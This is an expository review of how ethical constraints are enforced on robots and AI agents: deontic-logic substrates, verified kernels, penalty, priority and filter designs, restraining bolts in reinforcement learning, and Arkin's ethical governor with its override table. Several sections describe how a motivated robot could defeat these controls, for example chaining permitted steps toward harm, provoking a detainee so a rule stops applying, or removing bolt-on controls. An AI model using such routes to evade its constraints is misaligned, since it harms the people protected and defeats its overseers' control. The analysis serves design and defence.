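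One way to supply it is to turn the prohibition into a plain statement that the illegal act does not happen, $\neg\text{illegal-act}$, which produces the contradiction immediately. The printed premises fit this encoding, because they state as a fact that the robot takes care of the patient. But the encoding uses no deontic logic. The operator $Ob$ in COLT's description plays no part in the derivation, and ordinary propositional logic would find the same conflict.

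The alternative is to keep the operator and put the facts inside it. In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) did this for two hospital robots, one able to end a patient's life support and the other able to delay pain medication. They rated each combination of actions from worst to best. They then added a second version of each rating, stating that it holds in every acceptable world, so the prover could combine it with the robots' duties.

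Applied to the drug-selling example, the method could give these premises, where the second depends on the patient needing money and the fourth on there being no legal source:

1. $Ob(\text{take-care-of-needs})$
2. $Ob(\text{take-care-of-needs} \Rightarrow \text{give-money})$
3. $Ob(\text{give-money} \Rightarrow \text{have-money})$
4. $Ob(\text{have-money} \Rightarrow \text{sell-drug})$
5. $Ob(\text{sell-drug} \Rightarrow \text{illegal-act})$

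In standard deontic logic (SDL), if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, then its consequent is obligatory too. Applying this axiom to each conditional proves $Ob(\text{illegal-act})$. But the robot is also under the prohibition $Ob(\neg\text{illegal-act})$. SDL does not allow obligations to conflict, so the prover reports a contradiction.

The choice of encoding matters a lot for a robot that wants revenge. Putting the facts inside the obligation operator exposes two duties that the robot cannot both fulfil. But a self-defence module can store a desire to strike without declaring a duty to strike. The prover then finds no contradiction, because $\text{strike}$ and $Ob(\neg\text{strike})$ are consistent. To stop revenge, the substrate has to take the robot's planned actions as premises and treat each prohibition as a plain statement that the action does not happen.

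This works for plans but not for a record of what the robot has already done. If the robot strikes someone anyway, $\neg\text{strike}$ is false and must be removed. Otherwise, the robot's premises would contradict each other, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

SDL can also derive a contradiction from sensible rules. Suppose a robot ought not to injure anyone, and it ought to be the case that if it injures nobody, it does not call the trauma team. If it does injure someone, it ought to call the team. Once it has injured someone, SDL proves both that it ought to call the team and that it ought not to. This is a version of Chisholm's paradox, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention as one reason to treat SDL as only a first approximation. A substrate that relied on SDL might reject a module for containing good instructions about what to do after an accident.

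### Reject the module, or repair it

If the conflict appears while someone is installing a new module, the substrate can discard that module. This is simple, but the result depends on the order of installation. If COLT was installed before GEN, the robot keeps COLT and loses its ability to gather information.

A check at installation may also come too early. GEN cannot report that the historian is poor until the robot meets him, so both modules could pass that check at the factory and later conflict on the ward. The substrate would have to check again whenever the robot learned something relevant.

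The other option is to repair the contradictory premises. The substrate first isolates a minimal set of premises that lead to the contradiction. It then looks for the fewest additions, deletions or edits that make them consistent, much as earlier researchers had done for inconsistent databases. Finally, it makes the same changes in the modules.

If the prohibition is a plain statement, eight premises together produce the contradiction in the drug-selling example, and deleting any one of them removes it. The robot could give up the rule that caring for a poor patient means giving him money, but it could also forget that he is poor, forget that selling drugs is illegal, or drop its prohibition on illegal acts. Each option deletes one premise, so counting changes gives no reason to prefer the first. Someone would have to mark the prohibitions and the well-established facts as protected from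 deletion before the robot left the factory.

Applying a repair to a module may be harder than finding the repair. If COLT is a neural network, deleting a line from its description does not change the network, so an engineer may have to retrain it.

### Verified kernels and a verified stop rule

A substrate helps only if other programs cannot get around it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord were encouraged by work on *kernels*, the part of an operating system that controls access to the hardware. Researchers had proved mathematically that a whole kernel works as specified.

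The best-known example is the seL4 kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). Its developers used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that the code meets a formal specification. The first kernel verified this way, Kit, had only about 300 lines of machine language. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) notes that later seL4 proofs also cover the enforcement of access control, though at substantial cost.

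Access control is the part most useful to an ethical substrate. A proof that modules can send commands to the motors only through the substrate would rule out bypassing it. Kernel researchers know how to prove roughly this kind of property, but the proof would have to cover code outside the kernel too. seL4 is small partly because it leaves out complex parts such as memory management, which seL4's proof does not cover. Drivers for devices such as motors usually run outside this type of kernel as well.

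Proving that the substrate's *verdicts* are right requires a formal specification of right conduct. A kernel's specification can require that a program without permission never reads a certain piece of memory, but nobody has a comparable specification for what a robot owes to a dying man's daughter. In Nallur, Dennis and colleagues (2023), *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu still hold that only an ethical substrate can guarantee that a chosen ethical code stays in force against cybercriminals. But they also report that, as far as they can tell, every two of the main ethical theories are inconsistent with each other, so somebody has to choose which one the substrate will enforce.

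Even a complete proof applies only to the software that was verified. The 2015 chapter compares high-level ethical controls to the speed limiters in cars, which owners can often disable using instructions from the Internet, and the car drives just as well afterwards. Future 2 assumes that such easy removal is impossible, but the authors describe no hardware that would prevent thieves from replacing the whole operating system. A substrate could realistically make removal harder, because the thieves would have to rewrite the software that makes the robot move, but an insider could still reverse the substrate's rules.

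By 2025, engineers had verified much simpler constraints on real robots. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a separate safety agent to a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear facilities. The agent has one rule, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. They verified that the agent follows this rule with a model checker, which explores every possible run of a program. They used another tool to verify how the agent connects to the rest of the robot, then tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory. The agent therefore has a small override, partly backed by proof, over the navigation software that drives the robot toward its goal.

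The proof doesn't cover the sensors, and if the robot fails to detect a wall, the rule doesn't apply. Benjumea and colleagues recommend their design for bounded, structured places with well-defined hazards. The proof also doesn't cover the Robot Operating System (ROS), which is not an operating system but middleware that passes messages between a robot's programs. More than 1,250 companies use ROS, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare their fictional operating system to it. Benjumea and colleagues treat ROS's core message-passing software as unverifiable for their purposes, so an ethical substrate built into ROS today would rest on unverified code.

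Carmakers have also taken an interest in verified kernels. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on an operating system built on seL4, cites a 2024 keynote on the kernel's roadmap and impact at the electric-car company NIO. But a verified kernel does not by itself give a car an ethical substrate.

### What the authors had built

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require every plan, and every change to the robot's software, to go through the ethical system. They admit that their own system, the four-level stack behind Robert's demonstration, did not meet this requirement. It was attached to a robot control platform called DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect, Reflection and Cognition), which could call on the stack when a situation seemed ethically charged.

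They nevertheless consider the stack satisfactory for military use in the near term. This is hard to reconcile with their own argument, since the stolen NATO robot is a military robot with ethical controls above the operating system.

The researchers' laboratory had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots, so it could build only high-level modules that a hospital's IT staff or a thief could disconnect. The researchers acknowledge this and add that perfecting such modules would not help if someone disengaged them.

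They also admit that very few people are trained to verify software formally. The American defence research agency DARPA was then trying to turn verification problems into games that untrained players could solve without knowing it. Its games produced specifications, which the authors call the easier half of the job. Govindarajulu had designed games for the harder half, in which players find proofs that a program meets its specification.

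Verifying a substrate would be harder than verifying an ordinary kernel, because it would include both the kernel's work and a very expressive ethical logic. One proposed shortcut is to have the program justify each result with a proof, so that engineers need to verify only the small piece of code that checks proofs. That would work well when the substrate blocks an action, because it can produce the proof that the action breaks a rule. But the substrate approves an action when it has found no such proof, and with an expressive logic there may be no short justification for the checker to inspect.

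### Honest descriptions and enough time

The global check compares descriptions of modules, so it is only as good as those descriptions. The authors allow for a description to come with the module or for software to construct it automatically. The start-up that sells COLT has a commercial reason to leave out anything that might get its product rejected. The start-up also couldn't have listed the plan to sell methamphetamine, because COLT came up with that on the ward after watching television. Software couldn't fully solve this problem, because no general method can work out everything an arbitrary program will do.

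An honest engineer can also get the description wrong. In Nallur and colleagues, the computer scientist Louise Dennis gives the example of a smart home that must never take an action with a harmful intended consequence. If the household has to evacuate at night, the home should turn on the lights. But lights consume electricity, and if the engineer has recorded that as both harmful and intended, even a flawless ethical reasoner will leave them off. Dennis accepts that some robots need rigorous ethical reasoning behind every decision, but she thinks others may need only a governor with transparent rules.

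Logical inference also takes time. Furbach and colleagues timed a query about two robots with one possible action each, and two provers took about 2.5 and 2.6 seconds to answer it. Some of that was probably start-up time, and computers have become faster since 2015, but a robot's arm can hit someone in much less time. The work can also grow very quickly as statements are added. The drug-selling example has seven basic statements, which can be true or false in 128 combinations, while forty statements would have more than a trillion. Good provers skip most of these, but no known method is fast in every case, and in a logic as expressive as DCEC* a check may never finish.

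The substrate therefore needs a deadline, and its designers must decide what the robot does if the substrate hasn't finished evaluating an action by then. If the robot goes ahead, a forbidden action can get through because it is too complicated to evaluate in time. If the robot stops, it will sometimes stop halfway through lifting a patient out of bed.

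## Does a rule still hold when the motivation grows stronger?

Even if an ethical check finishes in time and nobody can remove it, a designer still has to decide how to combine its results with the robot's goals. The check on the guard robot deleted the forbidden action. A designer could instead penalize the robot for breaking a rule, or rank the rules above its goals. The choice matters a great deal when the robot's motivation is strong, and little otherwise.

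### A penalty, a priority and a filter

Let $U(a)$ be how much the robot's goals favour an action $a$. Let $V(a)$ be 1 if the action breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't.

A *weighted sum* subtracts a finite penalty $c$ for a violation, and the robot takes the action with the highest result:

$$\max_a \; \big[\,U(a) - c\,V(a)\,\big]$$

A *lexicographic priority* works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. The robot keeps the actions that do best on the rules and uses its goals only to choose among them:

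$$A_1 = \{a : V(a) \text{ is as low as possible}\}, \qquad \max_{a \in A_1} U(a)$$

A *filter* deletes every action that breaks a rule before the robot compares any goals:

$$\max_{a \,:\, V(a) = 0} U(a)$$

Arkin's ethical governor is a filter, and Asimov's ranked laws of robotics are a priority.

The numbers in this example are invented and use a new scale. Suppose that, given the guard robot's goals, restraining the detainee has a value of 1 and calling a human guard has a value of 0. The value of striking the detainee equals the strength of the robot's desire for revenge. Only striking breaks a rule, and the penalty for that is 10.

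| Revenge value | Score for striking, after the penalty | Choice with the penalty | Choice with a priority or a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2 | Restrain | Restrain |
| 12 | 2 | Strike | Restrain |
| 500 | 490 | Strike | Restrain |

The penalty stops working once the revenge value passes 11. A designer could raise the penalty to 1,000, but would then have to be sure that no motivation would ever pass 1,001, including any from modules nobody has written yet.

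Doubt also weakens a penalty. If the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the man is not attacking, the expected penalty for striking him is only 6. A revenge value of 8 then leaves a score of 2, which is higher than the score for restraining him. At that revenge value, the penalty prevents the strike only if the robot is more than 70% sure that the man is harmless.

Making the penalty infinite to solve both problems would leave the robot unable to distinguish a careful action from a reckless one if both carried some risk of a violation, because even a one-in-a-billion chance multiplied by infinity is infinity.

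When a rule works as a priority or a filter, the strength of the motivation makes no difference, because the robot never weighs $U$ against $V$. These designs have other drawbacks.

### When every action breaks a rule

Suppose the detainee with the broken wrist walks toward a door that has jammed open, and no human is near. The guard robot has three rules: never grip an injured man, never let a detainee leave, and never strike a detainee who is not attacking. Gripping him breaks the first rule, standing still breaks the second, and knocking him down breaks the third. A filter deletes all three actions and leaves the robot with none it may take. The designer can't fall back on making the robot stop, because stopping breaks the second rule.

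Giving the rules priority over the robot's goals can still lead to a terrible decision. If the robot only counts broken rules, all three actions tie at one violation each. Its goals then break the tie, so a robot with a revenge value of 12 knocks the man down, even though it never weighed revenge against the rules.

The remedy is to rank the rules against each other as well as above the robot's goals. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has the values "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open" and can satisfy only one of them. If the robot only counts the values it satisfies, the two choices are equally good, but if the first value ranks higher, it leaves the door open.

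Ranking can also excuse a robot too easily. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, considers a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. In the logic she uses, the stronger duty defeats the weaker one, so speeding counts as fully compliant. That seems right for the parent, who didn't cause the emergency, but wrong for a guard robot that left the door open itself. The same logic would also give that robot no reason to avoid such conflicts in future.

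A strict priority can also make a robot give up all its other goals for a trivial ethical gain. Suppose the man asks for water, and crossing the cell to bring it carries a one-in-a-million chance that the robot will stumble and hurt him. Staying still avoids that risk, so the robot never brings the water, however much its goals favour doing so. With a penalty of 10 for hurting him instead of a strict priority, the robot would bring the water, because the expected penalty is only 0.00001.

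Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) warn of the same problem in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. They note that in a risky environment, an agent with a strict priority can ignore its lower-ranked rules and its main task to avoid a slight increase in the risk of breaking a high-ranked rule. They use a looser ranking, in which a large improvement on a less important rule can outweigh a marginal loss on a more important one. This is more sensible in the water case, but it again allows some of the trade-offs that a strict priority was meant to prevent.

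Another repair is to treat small risks as equal. If the designer lets the robot disregard any risk of injury below one in 10,000, the robot can bring the water. But it can also swing its arm past the man's face whenever the chance of hitting him is just under that limit, and a robot with a grudge would prefer to. If it made that choice every second, it would hit him about once every three hours.

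### The degree of morality

Grandi and colleagues' ranking also includes the robot's own desires. They write each ethical value as a statement about a whole course of events, using a temporal logic with operators for "always" and "eventually". A value might require, for example, that the robot's plan never includes a dangerous action.

The designer sorts the values into ranked sets $\Omega_1, \dots, \Omega_m$. To compare two plans, the robot starts with the top set. If one plan satisfies every value in that set that the other plan satisfies, and at least one more, it wins. If both satisfy exactly the same values, the robot moves to the next set. The robot's desires form a set of their own, $\Omega_D$, which enters the ranking at position $\mu$:

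$$(\Omega_1, \dots, \Omega_{\mu-1}, \; \Omega_D, \; \Omega_\mu, \dots, \Omega_m)$$

The robot's *degree of morality*, $\mu$, ranges from 1 to $m+1$. At 1, the robot's desires come before every ethical value, and at $m+1$ they come last and only break ties.

In the paper's example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds a person blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying anywhere and dangerous near the operating theatre. Its most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to be annoying. Its desires are to arrive and to avoid delay.

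| Degree of morality | Ranking | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safety, politeness, delivery | Ask | Ask |
| 2 | Safety, delivery, politeness | Horn | Ask |
| 1 | Delivery, safety, politeness | Horn | Horn |

Grandi and colleagues suggest lowering the setting from 3 to 2 for an urgent delivery to an operation in progress. They also advise designers to restrict the range of settings so that a robot's goal cannot override its safety values. For this robot, that means allowing only 2 and 3.

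That advice is essential for a robot that wants revenge. The ranking ignores the strength of a desire, so a desire of 500 has no more influence than a desire of 1. But something has to set $\mu$. If the guard robot's software lowered $\mu$ as its retaliation level rose, much as the hospital robot's setting drops when a delivery is urgent, a strong enough desire for revenge would move above the rules. Restricting the range of $\mu$ protects only the values ranked above the lowest permitted setting. If $\mu$ can be 2 or 3, a rule against striking detainees is protected in the top set but not in the second.

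The scheme makes a robot's choices fairly easy to explain, because one value or one set of values always decides between two plans that differ in rank. But the model assumes that the outcome of each action is certain, that the environment is fully known, and that only the robot changes it. These assumptions would be optimistic for a hospital corridor. The model also deals poorly with values that a robot can satisfy to different degrees, such as causing as little pain as possible. The paper leaves testing the scheme on a robot for future work.

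### Robots that learn from reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a robot tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. The designer doesn't specify the value of each action, but can express a rule as part of the reward, or leave the reward alone and block actions from outside.

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, put the rule into the reward. They took the name from a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do. Their *restraining bolt* is a separate component with its own sensors. It tracks how far the robot has got toward satisfying a rule, passes that information to the robot, and adds a reward $r_i$ when the robot satisfies rule $i$. The robot therefore learns to maximise

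$$R_{agent} + \sum_{i \text{ satisfied}} r_i$$

One of the robots serves drinks and snacks at a party. It cannot tell guests apart or remember whom it has served, but the bolt can do both. The bolt's rule is that each guest gets exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor gets alcohol. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to follow the rule in about a minute.

A large enough reward can outweigh this kind of bolt, because the formula is a weighted sum of the robot's own rewards and the bolt's. The designer needs to know roughly how large the robot's own rewards are to scale the bolt's to match. De Giacomo and colleagues state that they do not guarantee obedience, even after training. Their experiments were also a mild test of the bolt. In the video game Breakout, for instance, the rule was to clear the columns of bricks from left to right, but the game rewarded the agent for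 hitting bricks in any order. The agent had to learn a harder way to play, but nothing comparable to revenge motivated it to break the rule.

Rewarding obedience has another drawback. A guard robot that earns a reward for every minute it holds a prisoner without hurting him has a reason to keep the prisoner longer. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore replaced the rewards with penalties for violations, but designers still had to find the right penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) presented an algorithm that calculates penalties large enough to enforce a given ranking of rules.

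For a fixed set of rewards, a weighted sum can work much like a priority, because a finite penalty can be large enough that the robot never gains by breaking the rule. But a penalty that was sufficient when the robot's reward for a blow was 8 may be too small after an update raises that reward to 12, so the engineers would have to recalculate the penalty after every change to the robot's motivations.

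The *normative supervisor*, which Neufeld and three co-authors introduced in 2021, is an external filter on a robot's actions. It translates the robot's current situation and its rules into *defeasible deontic logic*, a logic of duties in which rules can have exceptions. For example, the logic can represent a rule against proceeding at a red light that still permits turning right when that is safe. A theorem prover computes which actions the rules forbid, and the supervisor removes them from the robot's options. The prover's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, which is a big advantage over the more expressive logics proposed for an ethical substrate. As long as at least one permitted action exists, the robot cannot choose a forbidden one, however much reward it offers. If no permitted action remains, the supervisor recommends the actions that violate the rules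 least.

In lexicographic reinforcement learning, the agent learns separate estimates of the violations and the reward that will follow each action. It keeps the actions with the lowest estimated violations and picks the one among them with the highest estimated reward. At least in the formula, a larger reward therefore cannot make the agent choose an action with more estimated violations.

Neufeld compared these methods on a small version of the video game Pac-Man in which reward and rules conflict. Pac-Man earns 200 points for eating a frightened ghost, but doing so breaks the requirement that he be benevolent. The maze had 15 squares and one ghost. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

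| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical rule | 68.5% | 441.71 | 851 |
| Trained with a penalty or a priority | 82.0% | 433.74 | 142 |
| Filter only | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Trained with a penalty or a priority, plus a filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 1 |

The agent with the penalty and the agent that ranked the rule above every possible reward behaved exactly the same, and both still ate a ghost in roughly one game in seven. When Neufeld added the filter, almost all of these violations disappeared and the scores went up slightly, so the agents must nearly always have had a permitted action available. They probably broke the rule because their estimates of future violations were wrong. Giving the rule priority guarantees that an agent considers these estimates before its estimates of reward, but it doesn't correct them.

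The filter alone stopped Pac-Man from eating ghosts but made it play badly. Pac-Man had learned to play in a game that rewarded eating ghosts, and the filter intervened only at the last moment. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that follows a road until it reaches private property and then has to turn back, when it could have chosen another route at the start.

In a larger maze with two ghosts, the filter could not prevent every violation. Pac-Man sometimes got trapped between two frightened ghosts, and Neufeld presumes that Pac-Man then had to eat one. With only the filter, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. An agent trained with a penalty ate 34, presumably because it had learned to avoid some of these traps, and an agent with both ate 21. The agent with a strict priority stayed in its starting position, where it could not break the rule, and never played.

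None of this shows how strong a motivation the penalty can override, because a ghost was worth 200 points throughout. Finding that limit would require retraining the agent with the same penalty but with ghosts worth 400 points, 800 and so on.

### Permitted steps toward a forbidden result

A robot can sometimes get what it wants without taking any forbidden action. Suppose the guard robot is allowed to move detainees between cells, lock doors and leave to recharge. One detainee has damaged the robot's arm, and another has threatened to kill him. The robot puts the two men in the same cell, locks the door and goes to recharge. A filter that checks each action separately would allow all three.

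The strength of the motivation matters again here, even though the filter was supposed to make it irrelevant. If this detour loses the robot 9 points for neglected duties, a revenge value of 8 gives the plan a score of −1, so the robot does better by restraining the man, which scores 1. With a revenge value of 12, the plan scores 3 and the robot carries it out. The filter still blocks the direct blow at any revenge value, but a stronger desire makes longer ways around it worthwhile, even when they lose more points.

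The usual reply is to check whole plans. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* ranks plans using values such as "the man is never injured", which apply to everything that follows from a plan, so the plan to move the second detainee violates that value. Comparing two given plans takes a manageable amount of time. Finding out whether any better plan exists is much harder, and every known method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows.

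Nallur describes an earlier use of this idea, in which researchers used model checking to verify the plans of an autonomous aircraft. They proved that the aircraft would choose a plan that raised as few ethical concerns as possible. But they assumed that the designers had foreseen the situation in which the aircraft would operate.

A check on whole plans can only find harm that its model of the world predicts. This matters less if the robot plans with the same model. To use the second detainee as a weapon, the planner has to predict that he will attack, so the check can predict it too. If the check's model is poorer than the planner's, the check could miss harm that the plan relies on. That could easily happen if engineers kept the check small enough to verify and let the planner learn from large amounts of data.

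A learning robot might also arrive at the same three steps without predicting anything, because they once led to a reward. Training with a penalty helps, since the robot learns from later consequences as well as immediate ones. But learning agents usually discount later events. If the discount is 1% a second, a penalty of 10 for an injury ten minutes from now counts as about 0.02 now, and almost any immediate benefit outweighs it. The penalty also has no effect unless something recognises the eventual injury as a violation.

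Designers can forbid a step that tends to lead to harm. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), which rebuilds the normative supervisor with a different reasoning program, includes a rule against Pac-Man stopping where a ghost could run into him and be eaten. This works when the designer already knows which step is dangerous.

Another option is to monitor the robot's actions over time. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) proposes checks that run while an agent is operating. A particular sequence of past events triggers a check on whether a condition holds over a period of time, and a violation can trigger a repair, which may even replace part of the agent's software. For the guard robot, one grip on the injured wrist could start a check that allows no second grip for six hours. That would stop the repeated gentle grips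 that a filter on single actions lets through. Costantini presents such checks as a complement to restraining bolts. However, they catch only the patterns a designer has chosen to look for, and may catch them after some harm has occurred.

Even a check on complete plans can fail if the robot can change whether a rule applies. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this kind of problem *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what its designer intended. His tests distinguish cases where the agent makes a rule stop applying from cases where something else does. They also distinguish cases where the agent has a fully compliant route to the goal from cases where it doesn't.

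The guard robot's rule protects only detainees who are not attacking. The robot could stand too close to a detainee, block his way to the toilet and wake him every hour until he raised his fist, and then strike him. This plan would pass a check of all its steps together, because the robot never strikes a detainee who is not attacking. A rule against ever injuring a detainee would rule out the plan, but it would also stop the robot from using force to protect a human guard whom the detainee had attacked.

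## How does an ethical governor block a forbidden action?

A filter is easier to build if it has to check only one kind of action. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, designed for military robots, checks only the use of lethal force. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes Arkin as saying that the steps in his first long report on the design were "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

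The name comes from James Watt's governor, a mechanical device that kept a steam engine running within safe limits. Arkin calls his version, which sits just before the actuators, a "bolt-on component", so engineers could add it to a robot that already works. (A thief could presumably unbolt it too.)

### From a sensor reading to permission to fire

Suppose an armed drone flies over a group of people. In the notation that Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, takes from Arkin, each thing the drone perceives is a pair $(p, \lambda)$. The class $p$ is what the software takes the thing to be, such as a combatant, and $\lambda$ is how certain the software is. Each class has a threshold $\tau$, which someone sets before the mission. Below the threshold, the behaviour $\beta$ that would respond to the thing produces no response:

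$$\beta(p, \lambda) = \varnothing \quad \text{if } \lambda < \tau$$

For example, if the drone must be at least 0.95 certain that a man is a combatant to treat him as a target, and it is only 0.90 certain, it may try to get a better look at him but may not attack.

If the certainty is high enough, each of the drone's behaviours produces a response, and a coordinating function combines these responses into one command, such as bombing the group. Without a governor, that command would go straight to the weapon.

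For each proposed command, the governor first turns the command, the drone's perceptions and its knowledge of the mission area into a new set of short true-or-false statements. One might be that the target is inside a permitted attack zone, and another that the target is close to a hospital.

It then compares the statements with its stored constraints, each of which either forbids lethal force or obliges the robot to use it. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner give the example of a prohibition that applies when the drone has identified a target *and* the target is near a cultural landmark. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in long-term memory because they apply to every mission. Short-term memory holds the current mission's rules of engagement, which can contain both prohibitions and obligations. The logic is much simpler than DCEC*, the logic of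 belief and duty behind Robert's demonstration, because the laws of war are fairly explicit about what they forbid.

Arkin and his co-authors write the permission test as a series of nested if-statements, which amount to this formula:

$$\text{fire} \iff (\lambda \ge \tau) \,\wedge\, \neg(F_1 \vee \dots \vee F_m) \,\wedge\, (O_1 \vee \dots \vee O_n) \,\wedge\, P$$

Each $F_i$ is true when a prohibition applies, and each $O_j$ is true when an obligation to fire applies. $P$ is true when the robot can attack without causing more harm than the target's importance justifies. The mission must also be authorised, and a human must have accepted responsibility for it.

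If any part of the formula is false, the governor replaces the attack with no action or with an acceptable alternative. It also reports to the robot's planner and the human operator which constraint blocked the attack.

One prohibition is enough to block an attack, however many obligations favour it. As with any filter, the formula does not include the strength of the robot's motivation.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) sets the unusual requirement that a lethal action be obligatory as well as permissible, so the absence of a prohibition is not enough. A robot with no instructions about a target therefore does not fire on it. The governor also always treats holding fire as acceptable, which avoids the guard robot's problem at the jammed door, where every option broke a rule. Assuming that inaction is acceptable is reasonable for a drone,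 which can usually fly on, but would be a mistake for a robot carrying a patient.

The proportionality test $P$ is less strict than the prohibitions. The prototype starts with the most effective weapon and looks for a release position that violates no prohibition and causes the least estimated harm. If the harm is still too great, it tries a less effective weapon. The limit depends on the target's *military necessity*, rated from 1 to 5. At level 1 the prototype allows no collateral damage, and at level 5 it allows a lot.

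Arkin explained in an interview with Weng (*Technical challenges in machine ethics*, 2017) that a human assigns that level. A commander who badly wants a target destroyed can therefore make the proportionality test allow more civilian deaths by entering a higher level, but cannot override the prohibition on attacking a hospital. A robot that assigned the level itself could do the same to serve its own motives.

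### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, its own software for planning and simulating robot missions. A simulated drone flew a set route with orders to hunt for enemy soldiers and vehicles inside marked zones.

In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The software controlling the drone's behaviour issued a command to attack, but the governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and suppressed the command. The scenario is based on a real case from 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

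In another scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment block to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out every attack, and the drone had an obligation to engage convoys. The governor rejected release positions from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital. It eventually found one that spared both buildings, then permitted the attack, although the people in the taxi might die.

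These were demonstrations, and the accounts of them do not report the number of runs or a failure rate. The demonstrations show that the program applies its rules as intended when its inputs are correct. The simulation supplied those inputs, so the demonstrations did not test whether a real drone could tell mourners from soldiers.

The cemetery case meets one condition for an override, since the drone would have attacked without the governor. The researchers had set the controller to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have something to stop. But this was a fixed command that didn't come from a grudge or fear for the drone's own safety, and no scenario made it stronger. According to the formula, the command's strength should not matter as long as the controller has no other route to the weapon and cannot influence the evidence.

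Arkin also wanted to stop the controller from proposing such attacks. A part of his design called *ethical behavioural control* would put constraints inside each behaviour, so that commands would usually be acceptable before they reached the governor. Briggs's slides compare this to shovelling less coal into the steam engine. Arkin described his ideas for this part as initial thoughts. His final report to the army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), lists separate implementations of the governor and two other components, but not of ethical behavioural control.

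### Two keys to fire, one button to stop

Human operators may overrule the governor, either to forbid an attack it allows or to permit one it forbids. When this *operator override* permits an attack, a human is overriding the constraint, rather than the constraint overriding the robot's own motivations.

| Governor's verdict | Operator override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire |
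| Do not fire | On | Can fire |
| Fire | Off | Can fire |
| Fire | On | Cannot fire |

One operator can stop an attack without giving an explanation, but permitting a forbidden attack takes two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The software first lists every prohibition that the attack would violate, with the reasons, and the operator has to tick each one. It then sends a record to military lawyers and international authorities. According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin hoped this would discourage illegal attacks.

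Arkin and colleagues reason that once humans issue the override, the robot stops being autonomous and becomes an extension of them, so they must accept all responsibility. The case for having such an override comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that a statesman might have to break the laws of war to prevent an imminent catastrophe, and would bear the guilt for doing so. Arkin and colleagues would never let a robot make that decision, and they say it may be wise to leave this override out entirely.

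One reason to leave the table out is that it is an *exclusive or*, which means the weapon can fire when exactly one of the two inputs is positive. Suppose an operator switches the override on to stop an attack that the governor has permitted. The target then moves next to a hospital, and the governor changes its verdict to "do not fire". If the override is still on, the table now allows the drone to fire. The requirement for two people ought to prevent this, but only if the software stores "stop" and "fire anyway" as different commands.

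A *responsibility advisor* handles these overrides and also requires a human to accept responsibility before the mission starts. The operator reviews each obligation to use force, along with any prohibitions that have changed since training, and types their name. Arkin and colleagues report only one experiment in the 2009 paper. One of the researchers played an inexperienced user and planned two missions, and the advisor displayed the relevant rules. They had not yet tested whether its warnings make anyone behave better.

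The advisor was partly an answer to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody could justly take the blame for a war crime by an autonomous robot. The advisor makes clear who has agreed to take the blame, but blaming an operator for a recognition error that no one could have predicted is no fairer than before, and that unfairness was much of what worried Sparrow.

### Guilt after the fact

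The governor bases its decisions on predictions, which can be wrong. If an attack does more damage than expected, another component, the *ethical adaptor*, uses a number called guilt to restrict the robot's weapons. Arkin and colleagues say explicitly that the robot does not feel anything.

After each attack, the robot estimates the actual damage $d$ and compares it with the damage $\hat d$ that it predicted. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the adaptor calculates an amount of guilt $G$ and adds it to the running total $V$:

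$$G = a\left(\sum_k w_k x_k + b - \theta\right), \qquad V \leftarrow V + G$$

Here $x_k$ is the amount of one kind of harm and $w_k$ is its weight. The factor $a$ is smaller for more important missions, $b$ comes from operator input, and $\theta$ is a threshold for the individual robot. The formula adapts a psychological model of how likely people are to feel guilty.

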